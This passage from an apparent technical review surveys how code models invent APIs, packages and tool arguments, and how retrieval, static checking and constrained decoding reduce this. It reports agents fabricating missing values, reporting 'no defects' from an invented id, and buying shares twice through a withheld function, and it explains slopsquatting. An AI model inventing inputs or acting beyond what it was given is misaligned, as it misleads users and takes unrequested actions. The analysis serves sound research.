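Jain and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a tighter specification. They gave StarCoder2-3B the same CloudAPIBench tasks with different amounts of documentation, always for the correct function.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
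| Name and short description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

The list of arguments accounted for most of the increase in valid calls. A description of what the function does took more space but improved almost nothing over the name alone, because it doesn't specify what the function accepts. The full documentation was 13 times as long as the list and raised the share of valid calls by only two more percentage points.

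The test checked only whether a call's arguments fitted the signature, so a call that deletes the wrong object would still pass if it had the right argument names.

In practice, software also has to find the right documentation. An invented name often resembles the real one, so it makes a good search term. Jain and colleagues let the model write a first attempt, searched for functions with similar names, added what they found to the prompt and let the model try again. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar tool for a company's own code, *De-Hallucinator*, by Michael Pradel and Aryaz Eghbali.

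But the search can also return the wrong page. Jain and colleagues tested this by setting it to include the right function's documentation only half the time. GPT-4o's share of valid calls rose from 38.58% to 47.94% for rare functions but fell from 93.66% to 54.63% for common ones. Both results are about half, which suggests that GPT-4o followed whatever page it received, even when it would have written the correct call without help. The smaller models lost less on common functions, between 18 and 26 points. For StarCoder2-3B, documentation reduced valid calls to common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time.

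One remedy is to look up documentation only when the model seems not to know the function. Jain and colleagues added documentation if the first attempt named a function that doesn't exist, or if the model had given any token of the function's name a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, this meant looking up documentation for about half of the rare functions but only 3% of the common ones. Its overall share of valid calls rose from 66.40% to 74.60%, whereas adding documentation every time had lowered it to 51.45%. The probability GPT-4o gave a function's name was a good indicator of whether the call would be valid, but the code itself doesn't show that probability.

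These results are from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page. *Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Mali, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, reports a larger test in which the model wrote code for 7,784 tasks covering 1,946 AWS functions. Without help, 84.8% of the programs passed a check of their arguments against AWS's own description of each function, a higher starting rate than in the 2024 results. Most failures involved invalid or missing parameters. When the prompt included a compact "contract" that stated what the function accepts, 98.4% passed, which reduced the number of failures from about 1,180 to about 125.

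Adding a contract to every prompt made the process far more expensive, so Mali tried two cheaper methods. The first used a trained model to decide which tasks needed a contract. Its pass rate was 97.97%, although it still added contracts more often than necessary. The second sent failed programs back for repair with the checker's output, and its pass rate was 96.6%. Using both methods raised the pass rate to 98.63% at 1.16 times the original cost.

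Mali's static check doesn't run the program, so a program passes if its arguments fit the description, even if it would do the wrong thing. The contracts also contain the kind of information the checker looks for, so any model that copies accurately should score high. Still, the study shows that many invented parameters disappear when someone supplies the real ones. This matches Jain and colleagues' results for the list of arguments, on a much larger set of functions.

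### Invented package names

A model can also invent a whole package. Modern programs depend on packages that programmers download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. According to Communications of the ACM, Joseph Spracklen and other researchers analysed 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

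Spracklen's explanation is that a model writes a package name piece by piece, but only a limited number of packages exist. After a few plausible pieces, there may be no real package whose name begins that way. The model can't flag the problem in the middle of an import line, so it completes the name anyway.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement with five frontier models from 2026 and 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist. That is about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024, but open-weight models no longer do worse than closed ones. An invented package appeared in 2.2 to 3.4% of all responses.

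An earlier version of the study listed 127 package names that all five models had invented, but 26 of them were correct import names for packages with a different name, as `PIL` is for Pillow. The researchers then checked names against the live registries, and the corrected list has 104.

An invented function usually just crashes the program, but an invented package can let an attacker run malicious code. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm under an unused name. An attacker can ask models for code, note which non-existent packages they recommend, and register one of those names for a malicious package. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion will install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It works best with names that models invent repeatedly, and Spracklen's group found that many recur. Checking that a package exists doesn't protect against this once the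 attacker has registered the name.

Attackers seem to have made little use of this opportunity so far. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. The researchers had accidentally left their list of names public during that time, but the published names were registered no more often than the unpublished ones. Still, at least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed, and someone registered another with malware after the researchers had collected their data. An agent that installs packages without asking could install one of these without any mistake by a programmer.

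### What static analysis can catch

A program can often find a wrong name without running the code, because the name contradicts a written interface. Tileria and colleagues turned Android's official specification into a table of every class, constant and method. Their tool reads the generated code from left to right, works out what type of object each call returns, and looks up whether that type has the next method. It can therefore reject `setStreamType`, which exists elsewhere in Android but not on the object the model was building.

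The tool raised no false alarms on the 51 snippets. It found 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen's code and 90% of those in Codestral's. GPT-5 mini, given the same code to check, found 67% in Qwen's and 56% in Codestral's, and half of its alarms about Codestral's code were wrong. The tool missed arguments of the wrong type and some invented methods that shared a name with a real method that takes different arguments. Comparing the code with a correct solution did not reliably detect hallucinations, because a snippet with an invented name could score 0.96 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a standard measure of similarity.

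Python is harder to check because a variable's type may not be known until the program runs. Miranda-Pena and colleagues applied two widely used checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and one of their own to code from six models, most of them older or small. They report that static analysis tools flagged 14% to 85% of the programs with library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. Their own checker, built from the libraries' documentation, caught only 6% to 20%.

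However, a tool can flag a program without finding the hallucination. The researchers examined 600 of these programs by hand, 200 from each of three benchmarks, to check whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the hallucination itself and whether any static checker could have.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
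| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Existing checkers could therefore improve a great deal, but on BigCodeBench even an ideal one would miss about half of the cases. Some tools fail because a library's type information is incomplete. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list of options, but its type information doesn't record the number of dimensions, so the checkers accept a list of pairs. The researchers' own checker looked for calls that begin with a library's name, so it missed the invented parameter `punctuation_pattern` in a call to `CountVectorizer`, a text-processing class that the program had imported directly.

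Invented parameters are also hard to detect in functions that accept any keyword argument. The 1,951 samples in Erfanian and colleagues' DELULU have only 22 Python cases of an invented parameter, compared with 86 in TypeScript, because so many Python functions accept unknown arguments without raising an error. A misspelled safety option in such a call may produce no error from Python or a checker, and the function will run as if the option had not been set.

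A model can't always fix an invented name, even after a checker has found it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave faulty programs to o3-mini, an OpenAI model, along with the checker's report. For GPT-4's code on BigCodeBench, the share of programs that ran rose only from 79.6% to 80.4% with Pyright's reports, and about a third of the remaining errors still involved imaginary features. On DS-1000, the share that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, and imaginary features fell from 8.1% to 2.4% of errors. Mali's repairs look far more successful, but the checker there had a complete description of each AWS function, and the same checker was used to judge whether a repair had succeeded, whereas Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran the repaired programs.

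Some of the apparent hallucinations in the sample were caused by prompts that didn't specify the input or output, rather than by the model. If a prompt says only "Dataset", for example, a model may write code for a table with named columns when the test supplies a plain NumPy array. The program then crashes with the same kind of error as an invented method. Such cases made up more than a third of the apparent hallucinations on Odex and BigCodeBench, but only 1.1% on DS-1000, whose prompts are longer on average. Clearer prompts can prevent these errors by supplying the missing information, which even a better checker can't do.

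Even with a complete specification, a checker can only establish that a call is valid. Maninger and colleagues note that static analysis of web requests can identify a URL that a service doesn't define but can't determine whether a real URL does what the user asked. If someone asks to hide a shared calendar and the program calls the endpoint that deletes it, the checker reports no error because every name in the request is correct.

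## Constrained decoding: restricting output to a schema, grammar or type system

Before a model adds each token, constrained decoding blocks all the tokens that can't lead to a valid output. The rules for what is valid can come from a schema or from a programming language's grammar or type system. A checker, by contrast, finds an invented name only after the model has written it, and the model may then fail to repair it.

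### Masking one token at a time

The method adds a second program to the loop in which a model writes. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* calls it a completion engine, and the loop then runs as follows:

1. The engine reads the output so far and updates its state, which is its position in the rules. Inside the brackets of a function call, for example, the state includes the parameters that the call already has.
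2. It tests every token in the model's vocabulary and marks it 1 if the output could validly continue with it and 0 if not. This list of ones and zeros is the mask.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the output and returns to the first step. The token that ends the output stays blocked until the output is complete.

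If p(t) is the model's probability for a permitted token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u)

where the sum runs over all permitted tokens u.

Suppose `fetch_backups` accepts two parameters, `timeout` and `retries`, and each name is a single token. The model gives `time_out` a probability of 0.5, `timeout` 0.3 and `retries` 0.2. The function has no `time_out`, so the engine blocks it. The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives `timeout` 0.6 and `retries` 0.4.

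Python will accept the call whichever name the model writes, but the call may still be wrong. The mask contains information about the function but not about the request. If the programmer wanted three retries, the most likely output is now a timeout that nobody requested.

The loop can also reach a point where no token is valid. In one of the web-request experiments described below, this happened to CodeT5+ 6B, a small and fairly old model, on 43 of 395 tasks, though almost never to the other models.

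### How masking distorts the model's choices

Before masking, the model assigned a total probability of 0.8 to two spellings of the timeout parameter. After masking, `timeout` has a probability of only 0.6, because rescaling spreads the misspelled name's probability across all the permitted names, including `retries`.

Real tokens are often shorter than a name, which changes the result. If the model writes `time` first and then either `out` or `_out`, the engine allows `time` because a legal name begins with it. The model picks `time` with a probability of 0.8, and the engine then allows only `out`. `timeout` therefore has a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6, although the model and the rules are the same.

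That happens to help here, but it can also do harm. Suppose a programmer wants to delete all but the newest five backups. The company's function takes either `max_count`, the number of backups to keep, or `keep_days`, the number of days of backups to keep. The model gives the invented name `keep_last` a probability of 0.70, `max_count` 0.25 and `keep_days` 0.05.

| | Model alone | Only legal names, rescaled | Masked token by token |
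|---|---|---|---|
| `keep_last` (invented) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| `max_count` (correct) | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| `keep_days` (legal but wrong) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The last column applies when the model writes `keep` before the rest of the name, which it does with a probability of 0.75, usually to continue with `_last`. The engine allows `keep` because `keep_days` is legal, then blocks `_last`. That leaves only `keep_days`, the name to which the model gave the lowest probability. The program calls the function with `keep_days=5`. If the company makes one backup a week, that deletes all but the latest one, whereas `keep_last=5` would have stopped with an error.

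The exact calculation would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model's continuation after it is legal. For `keep`, that chance is 0.05/0.75, or about 7%. An ordinary engine checks only whether a legal continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write one.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call correcting this error "grammar-aligned decoding", in a paper of that name. Their algorithm samples repeatedly, records which beginnings led to blocked tokens, and lowers the probability of those beginnings in later samples. With enough samples, its outputs approach the proportions in the middle column. A simpler way to get those proportions is to let the model generate without constraints and discard every illegal result. That would take about three attempts on average in this example, but could take thousands for a long output with many rules.

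Always choosing the most likely token doesn't avoid the problem, since `keep` is the most likely first token anyway.

### From an API description to a set of rules

To constrain calls to a web service, software needs a description of the service's interface that it can apply to unfinished code. Many services publish one in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists each endpoint with its parameters, their types and whether they are required. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* presents a program that translates such a description into regular expressions, which are patterns that text must match. All five researchers who built WAPIIBench worked on the paper.

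The patterns restrict each part of the request according to what the model has already written. Once the model has written the HTTP method, the engine permits only URLs that exist with that method. Once the URL is complete, it permits only that endpoint's parameters, each in the part of the request where it belongs. After a parameter's name, it permits only a value of the right type or a variable. The patterns also block duplicate parameters, and they block the closing bracket until every required parameter is present, whether or not the model has a value for it.

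This has to work for large services and for calls that list their parameters in any order. GitHub's description has 523 endpoints. The researchers' program processed the descriptions of 34 real services, and its patterns correctly classified all 125 test snippets.

Still, the patterns don't cover everything in a description. They check that a value is a number but not that it is within the permitted range, and they don't check that a string is an email address. Some limits appear only in prose, such as the maximum of 250 entries per page of results in Google Calendar's description, so the engine would let a model request 5,000. If the code passes a variable, the engine can't check its value.

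In other places, the patterns are too strict. For technical reasons, they allow at most five items in a list, which was enough for the test tasks. But a model that had to invite six people to a meeting couldn't include all six in the request. If it closed the list after the fifth, the request would match the pattern, but one person would get no invitation.

### Constraints and documentation compared

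The researchers tested the constraints on the 395 WAPIIBench tasks with 23 open models. They also tested retrieval, both alone and combined with the constraints. For retrieval, software searched the service's description and added the five most relevant endpoints to the prompt. As in the original benchmark, the starter code either stopped after `axios.` (full completion) or already included the method and URL (argument completion).

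| Average over the open models | Correct, full completion | Illegal endpoint | Correct, argument completion | At least one illegal argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 9% | 22% | 26% | 39% |
| Retrieval | 14% | 4% | 25% | 15% |
| Constraints | 28% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Both | 37% | 0% | 48% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the method, because the engine blocks every illegal name. They show that the translation worked. The increase in correct requests is more informative, because the engine had no access to the solutions.

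In the paper, the average gain from constraints was 209% for full completion and 143% for argument completion. These figures average each model's relative gain, so the weakest models affect them most. StarCoder 3B went from 5% to 32% correct, a gain of 558%, while Code Llama 70B went from 30% to 50%, a gain of 65%.

Part of the improvement has little to do with invented names. Seven of the models wrote no runnable code in full completion until the constraints forced them to use the correct syntax, after which they got between 7% and 34% of the tasks right. The constraints also helped the other models, raising their average from about 12% to about 32%.

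The documentation helped less than the work of Jain and colleagues might suggest, where a list of the right function's arguments more than doubled the share of valid calls. The search returned the right endpoint among its five results for 95% of tasks, so it wasn't the main obstacle. But the models tended to use whatever parameters they saw. Asana has an optional parameter, `opt_pretty`, that makes replies easier to read. It appears in the description of every Asana endpoint, and the models often added it despite an instruction in the prompt not to include unnecessary parameters. Such a call is valid, which was all that Jain and colleagues checked, but it fails a test that compares the whole request with the correct one.

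This also explains why adding documentation to the constraints helped in one setting and hurt in the other. In full completion, the documentation helps a model find the endpoint. In argument completion, the model already has the endpoint, and the documentation mostly exposes it to more optional parameters, which the engine must allow because they are legal. Results varied widely between models. With constraints and documentation combined, DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 67% of the full-completion tasks right, the highest share of any open model, while Code Llama 13B fell to 7%, from 28% with constraints alone.

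With constraints, Code Llama 70B got 72% right in argument completion, compared with 59% for GPT-4o, which the researchers couldn't constrain because its weights are not public. But GPT-4o scored 77% on the same tasks in the original benchmark study by Maninger and colleagues, and the researchers attribute the differences between the two studies to minor changes in the prompt and the software. If such changes can lower a model's score by 18 points, a 13-point lead isn't strong evidence that the constrained model is better. The open models also date from 2024 or earlier, and none had the extra training that makes a model follow instructions.

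Constraints also produced more broken code. Among models that could write runnable code, the share of programs that ran fell from 92% to 81% in full completion and from 98% to 85% in argument completion. Some of the broken programs were incomplete, and others failed when they ran. The paper suggests that constraints may have caused this by distorting the model's probabilities, but doesn't test it.

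The code that did run is a larger concern. In full completion, constrained programs ran on about 81% of tasks but were correct on only 28%, so on roughly half of the tasks the model wrote a legal but incorrect request. Without constraints, some of those requests would have gone to a URL that doesn't exist, and the server would have refused them. The server may carry out a legal request even if it is the wrong one. The researchers recommend constraints "unconditionally" for web API calls. That seems right for an editor that suggests code to a programmer, but too strong for an agent that sends requests without review.

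A second set of 28 tasks came from real code on GitHub. The models did better on these even without constraints, probably because popular services are common in training data. That left less room for improvement. Constraints raised the average from 40% to 50% in full completion and from 53% to 63% in argument completion. Six of the 23 models got worse at full completion. Code Llama 70B, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, but that is a difference of only three of the 28 tasks.

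### How much of a schema the tools enforce

Most developers give a schema to an existing tool instead of writing their own engine, and assume the output will match it. JSON Schema, the usual language for this, can specify names and types, as well as the length of a list, the range of a number and the pattern a string must follow. A tool that doesn't support one of these rules may reject the schema, or accept it and leave the rule out of the mask.

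In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six tools on schemas from real software. Four are open source (Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar), and the other two are built into OpenAI's and Google's services. The collection contains 9,558 schemas, from short function signatures to configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The experiments left out the easiest and hardest groups of schemas.

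For each tool, they distinguish declared coverage, the number of schemas it accepts, from empirical coverage, the number that lead to output a separate validator approves. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it indicates how far a developer can rely on a tool once it has accepted a schema. Developers really want true coverage, the number of schemas for which the tool permits every output that fits the schema and no others. Testing cannot measure this because most schemas allow an unlimited number of outputs.

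The best tool supported twice as many schemas as the worst. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of eight groups of schemas and Llamacpp on the other two. The commercial services had the lowest coverage on all but one group, yet their compliance rates were very high, so they seem to reject schemas they can't enforce. For most developers, rejecting a schema is safer than silently dropping one of its limits, because rejection produces an error message at once, while a dropped limit lets through a value the developer believes to be impossible.

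Outlines had a lower compliance rate, mainly because it timed out. It took between 40 seconds and ten minutes to process some common rules, such as a list's minimum length, and Geng and colleagues counted anything over 40 seconds as a failure. Without constrained decoding, a model did acceptably on easy and medium schemas but much worse on hard ones.

These results are limited because the researchers generated only one output per schema, using a model with just 1 billion parameters, and an output can satisfy a rule by luck even if the tool doesn't enforce it. Guidance's developers also host the benchmark, in which Guidance did best. Developers update such tools often, so the rankings from early 2025 may no longer hold.

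Constraints can slow a model down or speed it up, depending on the engine. The prototype engine for web requests slowed StarCoder2 from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. In the tests by Geng and colleagues on a set of function signatures, Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with Outlines and 6 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than no constraints because it skips the model when the rules determine the next tokens. In the example above, only `out` can follow `time`, so an engine can add it without running the model.

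### Type systems

A schema is fixed before the model starts, but the valid names in a program depend on the code so far. If `backups` is a list, `backups.length` is valid TypeScript and `backups.size` isn't, but the reverse is true for some other kinds of object. A grammar accepts both expressions because both are correct syntax.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an engine that tracks the type of every variable and expression as the model writes TypeScript. The engine permits a token only if the program could still end up with correct types. Suppose a function must return text, and the model has written `return count`, where `count` is a number. The statement can't end there, but the engine shouldn't block `count`, because `count.toString()` would be valid. So it searches for a chain of methods and operators that leads from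 a number to text. If one exists, the model may continue, but it can't end the statement until the expression has the right type.

The checker by Tileria and colleagues uses similar information to reject `setStreamType` in finished Android code. Type constraints would have prevented the model from writing that method.

On TypeScript versions of the HumanEval and MBPP exercises, type constraints reduced compilation errors by more than half. They also increased the share of programs that passed the tests, whether models were writing, translating or repairing code. Most compilation errors in such code are type errors rather than syntax errors, so a grammar alone would have prevented few of them.

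But a type only loosely describes what a value means. The timeout in `fetch_backups` is a number whether it is in seconds or milliseconds, and a backup's id is text whether it belongs to staging or production. An engine that enforces types accepts either unit and either id. The method also needs declared types, which much Python code lacks, and a separate engine for each language.

### Does a fixed format make models reason worse?

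A model often solves a problem better if it writes out the steps first, but a strict format can prevent this. If a schema contains only an answer field, the mask stops the model from writing any steps before its answer.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which compared free text with formats such as JSON on reasoning problems, including school mathematics and a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. Models reasoned worse in the fixed formats, generally more so as the formats got stricter, but a fixed format helped on some classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. Part of the decline in reasoning came from the order of the fields. In the letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON replies all put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't affect the answer.

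In *Say What You Mean* (2024), .txt, the company behind Outlines, disputed the conclusion. It repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and argued that the original prompts for structured output had been poor. With better prompts and a schema that left room for reasoning before the answer, structured output scored one to four percentage points higher than free text on each task. Geng and colleagues likewise found that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4%, even on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers need very little structure.

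Both replies come from people who develop tools for constrained decoding, and the gains they report are small enough that a change of prompt could reverse them. But they show that a schema needn't harm reasoning. Tam and colleagues also included formats requested only in the prompt, where awkward wording can lower a model's score without any masking, while the replies tested masks with carefully chosen schemas. Together, the results suggest that the harm comes mostly from schemas that force the model to answer too early.

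In code, the rules may exclude the form of a call that a model is used to writing. The engine for web requests accepts `axios.post(...)` but not the equivalent `axios.request(...)`, and *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* notes that some models might do better with the second form. The engine does let the model reason freely before a call, because its rules apply only from `axios.` to the end of the call. However, the start of a call is hard to recognize reliably. If a model mentions `axios.` in a comment while reasoning, the rules take effect there, and the model has to turn its comment into a web request.

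## Values nobody supplied: required fields and missing arguments in tool calls

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete last night's backup, and the company backs up both staging and production every night. The tool `delete_backup` requires an environment and an id. Constrained decoding can ensure that the call includes both, but it also allows `env="production"` even though nobody mentioned production.

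The model can fill in a value, ask the user for one, or say that it can't carry out the request. Its choice depends on its training and on the output format, which may not allow a question or a refusal.

### Removing "unknown" from the list

Suppose the company also has a demo environment, and the schema lets `env` be "staging", "production", "demo" or the escape value "unknown". For simplicity, each value is a single token.

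| Value of `env` | Probability with "unknown" allowed | Probability with "unknown" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "staging" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "production" | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "demo" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the schema doesn't allow "unknown", masking divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.10. The model then names an environment every time, and names production 30% of the time. The finished call doesn't include the original probabilities, so it looks the same as a call from a model that had good reason to choose production.

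Adding "unknown" back to the schema helps only if the model gives it a high probability. A model that gives it a probability of 0.02 will still name an environment 98% of the time. A model may also fill in the field when no mask forces it to, because developers train models to follow schemas that appear only in the prompt.

### One question in four formats

*PhantomFill*, by the independent researcher Rana Muhammad Usman, reports how often models use an escape value when they have one. In the main test, the thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting to 40 made-up social-media posts whose replies were missing. They answered once in a few sentences of free text and once in a JSON form where every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null. A stricter form had no escape values and required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.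 Any concrete claim about the reaction counted as a fabrication.

| Share of answers with an invented reaction | Free text | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65 to 100% | 92 to 100% | 100% |

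The format affected GPT-5.5 most clearly. It invented a reaction in one of 40 free-text answers, never when the form had escape values, and every time when the form had none. The model could evidently detect that the information was missing, but it still filled in the form without them.

With required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in every answer. Nine of those ten are open-weight models that had already invented one in most of their free-text answers, so the required fields can't explain most of their inventions.

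The results with escape values are more informative, because a model could then follow the format and still be honest. GPT-5.5 and Opus nearly always used the escape value, while most of the open-weight models almost never did. The paper's abstract overstates this by claiming that all nine ignored the option, when Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials.

Haiku's 0% with required fields has a different cause. In all 40 trials it replied in prose instead of the required format, explaining why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects JSON will stop with an error on such a reply, which is inconvenient but safer than an invented reaction. However, many programs respond to invalid JSON by asking the model again. A program that retries until the reply fits the schema will end up with an invented reaction, because no honest reply fits.

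In the fourth format, software enforced the schema as the model wrote, so the model could not reply in prose. Usman tested five open-weight models this way, with 40 trials each. They invented a reaction in 98 to 100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them. None used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models used one for a less important field, the level of controversy, 12 times in total.

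*PhantomFill* interprets this as evidence that the models can produce the escape value but use it selectively, avoiding it where it would replace an answer. A simpler explanation is that they gave it a low probability in the main fields and a slightly higher one in the controversy field. The experiment recorded only the models' outputs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, allowing an escape value is not enough to make these models use it reliably.

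Instructions didn't reliably help. In an earlier version of the task, a system instruction not to infer sentiment reduced inventions in free text from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials. A developer who relies on such an instruction and later switches to required fields could lose the protection without noticing.

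The type of field also mattered. In a second test, 20 support tickets recorded that a customer had called but included no transcript of the call. In all 20, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer, typically "frustrated", from a closed list that left no room to say the information was missing. The quotation field accepted any text, and there the model never invented a quote but wrote that none was available. The three Claude models invented nothing on the tickets, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts, so a model's rate of invention on one kind of form doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly.

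Each result comes from 40 trials, so only the large differences are reliable. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's 2% result runs from 0 to 13%, and the interval for its 100% result starts at 91%. Usman reached the commercial models through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. The forms dealt with posts and tickets, not code, so the percentages don't show how often a coding agent would make up a backup ID.

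### An invented id that returned good news

Unless the developer requires a tool call on every turn, a model with tools can usually write an ordinary message to the user instead of calling one. This lets it avoid inventing a missing value, which it can't do when it has to fill in a required form. But models often make the call anyway.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from Siemens Digital Industries Software in which an agent answered questions about a simulated factory by calling analysis tools. When a user asked about defect trends at the bonding station, the model, Qwen3-32B, passed "BOND-1" as the `station_id`, a parameter that accepted any text. The station's real id was S4. The query ran normally and found no records, so the agent reported that the station had excellent quality and no defects. The station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on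 the line that week.

A search with an invented id returns an empty result, just as a correct search does when there is nothing to find. The agent could not tell the two apart from the result alone.

Chethan then measured how often this happened, using twelve tools and 72 ordinary questions about six simulated sites, such as an aircraft factory and a warehouse. The model answered each question once with parameters that accepted any text and once with parameters that accepted only the site's own ids. It invented 31 ids (43%) when the parameters accepted any text and none when they were restricted, and all 72 of the restricted calls were correct.

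For the first condition, the text counts 27 empty results among the 31 invented ids, but the results table lists them separately, and only the table's figures add up to the total of 72. Only 14 of the 72 ids matched the database, so the true rate of wrong ids may be well above 43%.

The zero follows from the design, because the system rejects any id that isn't on the list. The 72 correct calls are more informative, since the model still had to match "the bonding station" to S4. But the list both gave the model the existing ids and what they referred to, and blocked all others. Without the list, the model could only guess that the bonding station was S4, so even a much better model would have had to ask or look it up. Chethan acknowledges that other methods, such as giving the model examples of valid ids, might also work, but didn't test them. When Jain and colleagues added a list of real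 arguments to the prompt and blocked nothing, the share of valid calls more than doubled, so information alone may account for much of the improvement here too.

The experiment used one model and data the researcher had generated. Five of the six sites had only six stations, while a real plant may have thousands of machines, too many to list in a prompt. Chethan's system also has a check that would suit larger sites. It stops a call with an unknown id before the query runs and returns the valid ids so the model can try again.

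The questions were also unambiguous. If a user asks about "the third station" and two lines each have one, a closed list can't show which one they mean. The model would pick a real station, and the user would receive a plausible report about the wrong machine, which is harder to notice than an empty result.

### Missing arguments in a conversation

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, includes conversations that test how a model responds when something it needs is missing. In 200 of them, a user's message leaves out a value that a function requires, and the model should ask for it. The user supplies the value in the next message. In another 200, the function itself is unavailable for one turn, and the model should say that it can't do the task.

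Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, compared how often 26 models did so with how often they passed the benchmark.

| | Asked (value missing) | Passed | Refused (function missing) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
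| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

xLAM-2-70b, an open model trained specifically for tool calls, had the highest pass rates in both groups but rarely asked or refused. It could pass because the benchmark checks the state of the simulated system and skips the turns in which the model should do nothing. In one example, a model passed "my_token" as an access token that the user hadn't provided. The user supplied the real token in the next message, the model called the function again, and the conversation passed.

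GPT-5, by contrast, asked in nearly every conversation with a missing value but passed only 41%, mostly because it later chose a wrong tool or argument.

The percentages for asking and refusing are approximate because Zhao and colleagues searched the models' messages for typical phrases. A match at any point in a conversation counted, even if the model was asking about something else. They recounted turn by turn for seven model families and found the same pattern.

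The harm an invented call does depends on the function. A call with a fake token will normally just fail. In another conversation, the benchmark withheld `place_order`, a function for buying shares, and the user asked to buy Tesla stock. xLAM-2-8b called the missing function anyway, with correct arguments. When the function became available in the next turn, the model called it again and bought the shares twice. Two copies of a language model reviewed 78 conversations in which xLAM-2-8b should have refused but didn't, and found that it had called the missing function in 92% of them.

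Most general-purpose models asked for missing values more readily than they refused impossible tasks. When a user told Qwen3-8B to fill up the car without giving an amount, it asked how many liters. When the refuelling function was missing, it skipped that step without comment and started the engine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking resembles ordinary conversation, whereas refusing conflicts with training that rewards tool calls. They didn't test this explanation, and GPT-5.4 refused more often than it asked. Size seems to matter less than training. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters asked in 78.5 to 84% of the conversations with a missing value.

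A wrong guess can also remain in place after the user corrects it. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The model guessed Apple, looked up its stock symbol and added it. When the user explained that the company was Zeta Corp, the model added Zeta but didn't remove Apple.

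Some newer benchmarks score such behaviour separately from the outcome. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), which tests voice agents on tasks such as rebooking flights, counts a conversation as accurate only if the final database is correct and the agent's actions agree with its instructions, the tool results and what the user said.

### Training and prompting models to ask

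Zhou and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, to make better decisions. They used When2Call, a set of tasks in which the model must decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for information or say that it can't help. They compared a simple reward for the right decision with their method, TRUST, which gives a larger reward when the model is more confident in the right decision than in a wrong one.

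| | Unsupported tool calls | Direct answers when it shouldn't give one | Passed BFCL conversations with a missing value |
|---|---|---|---|
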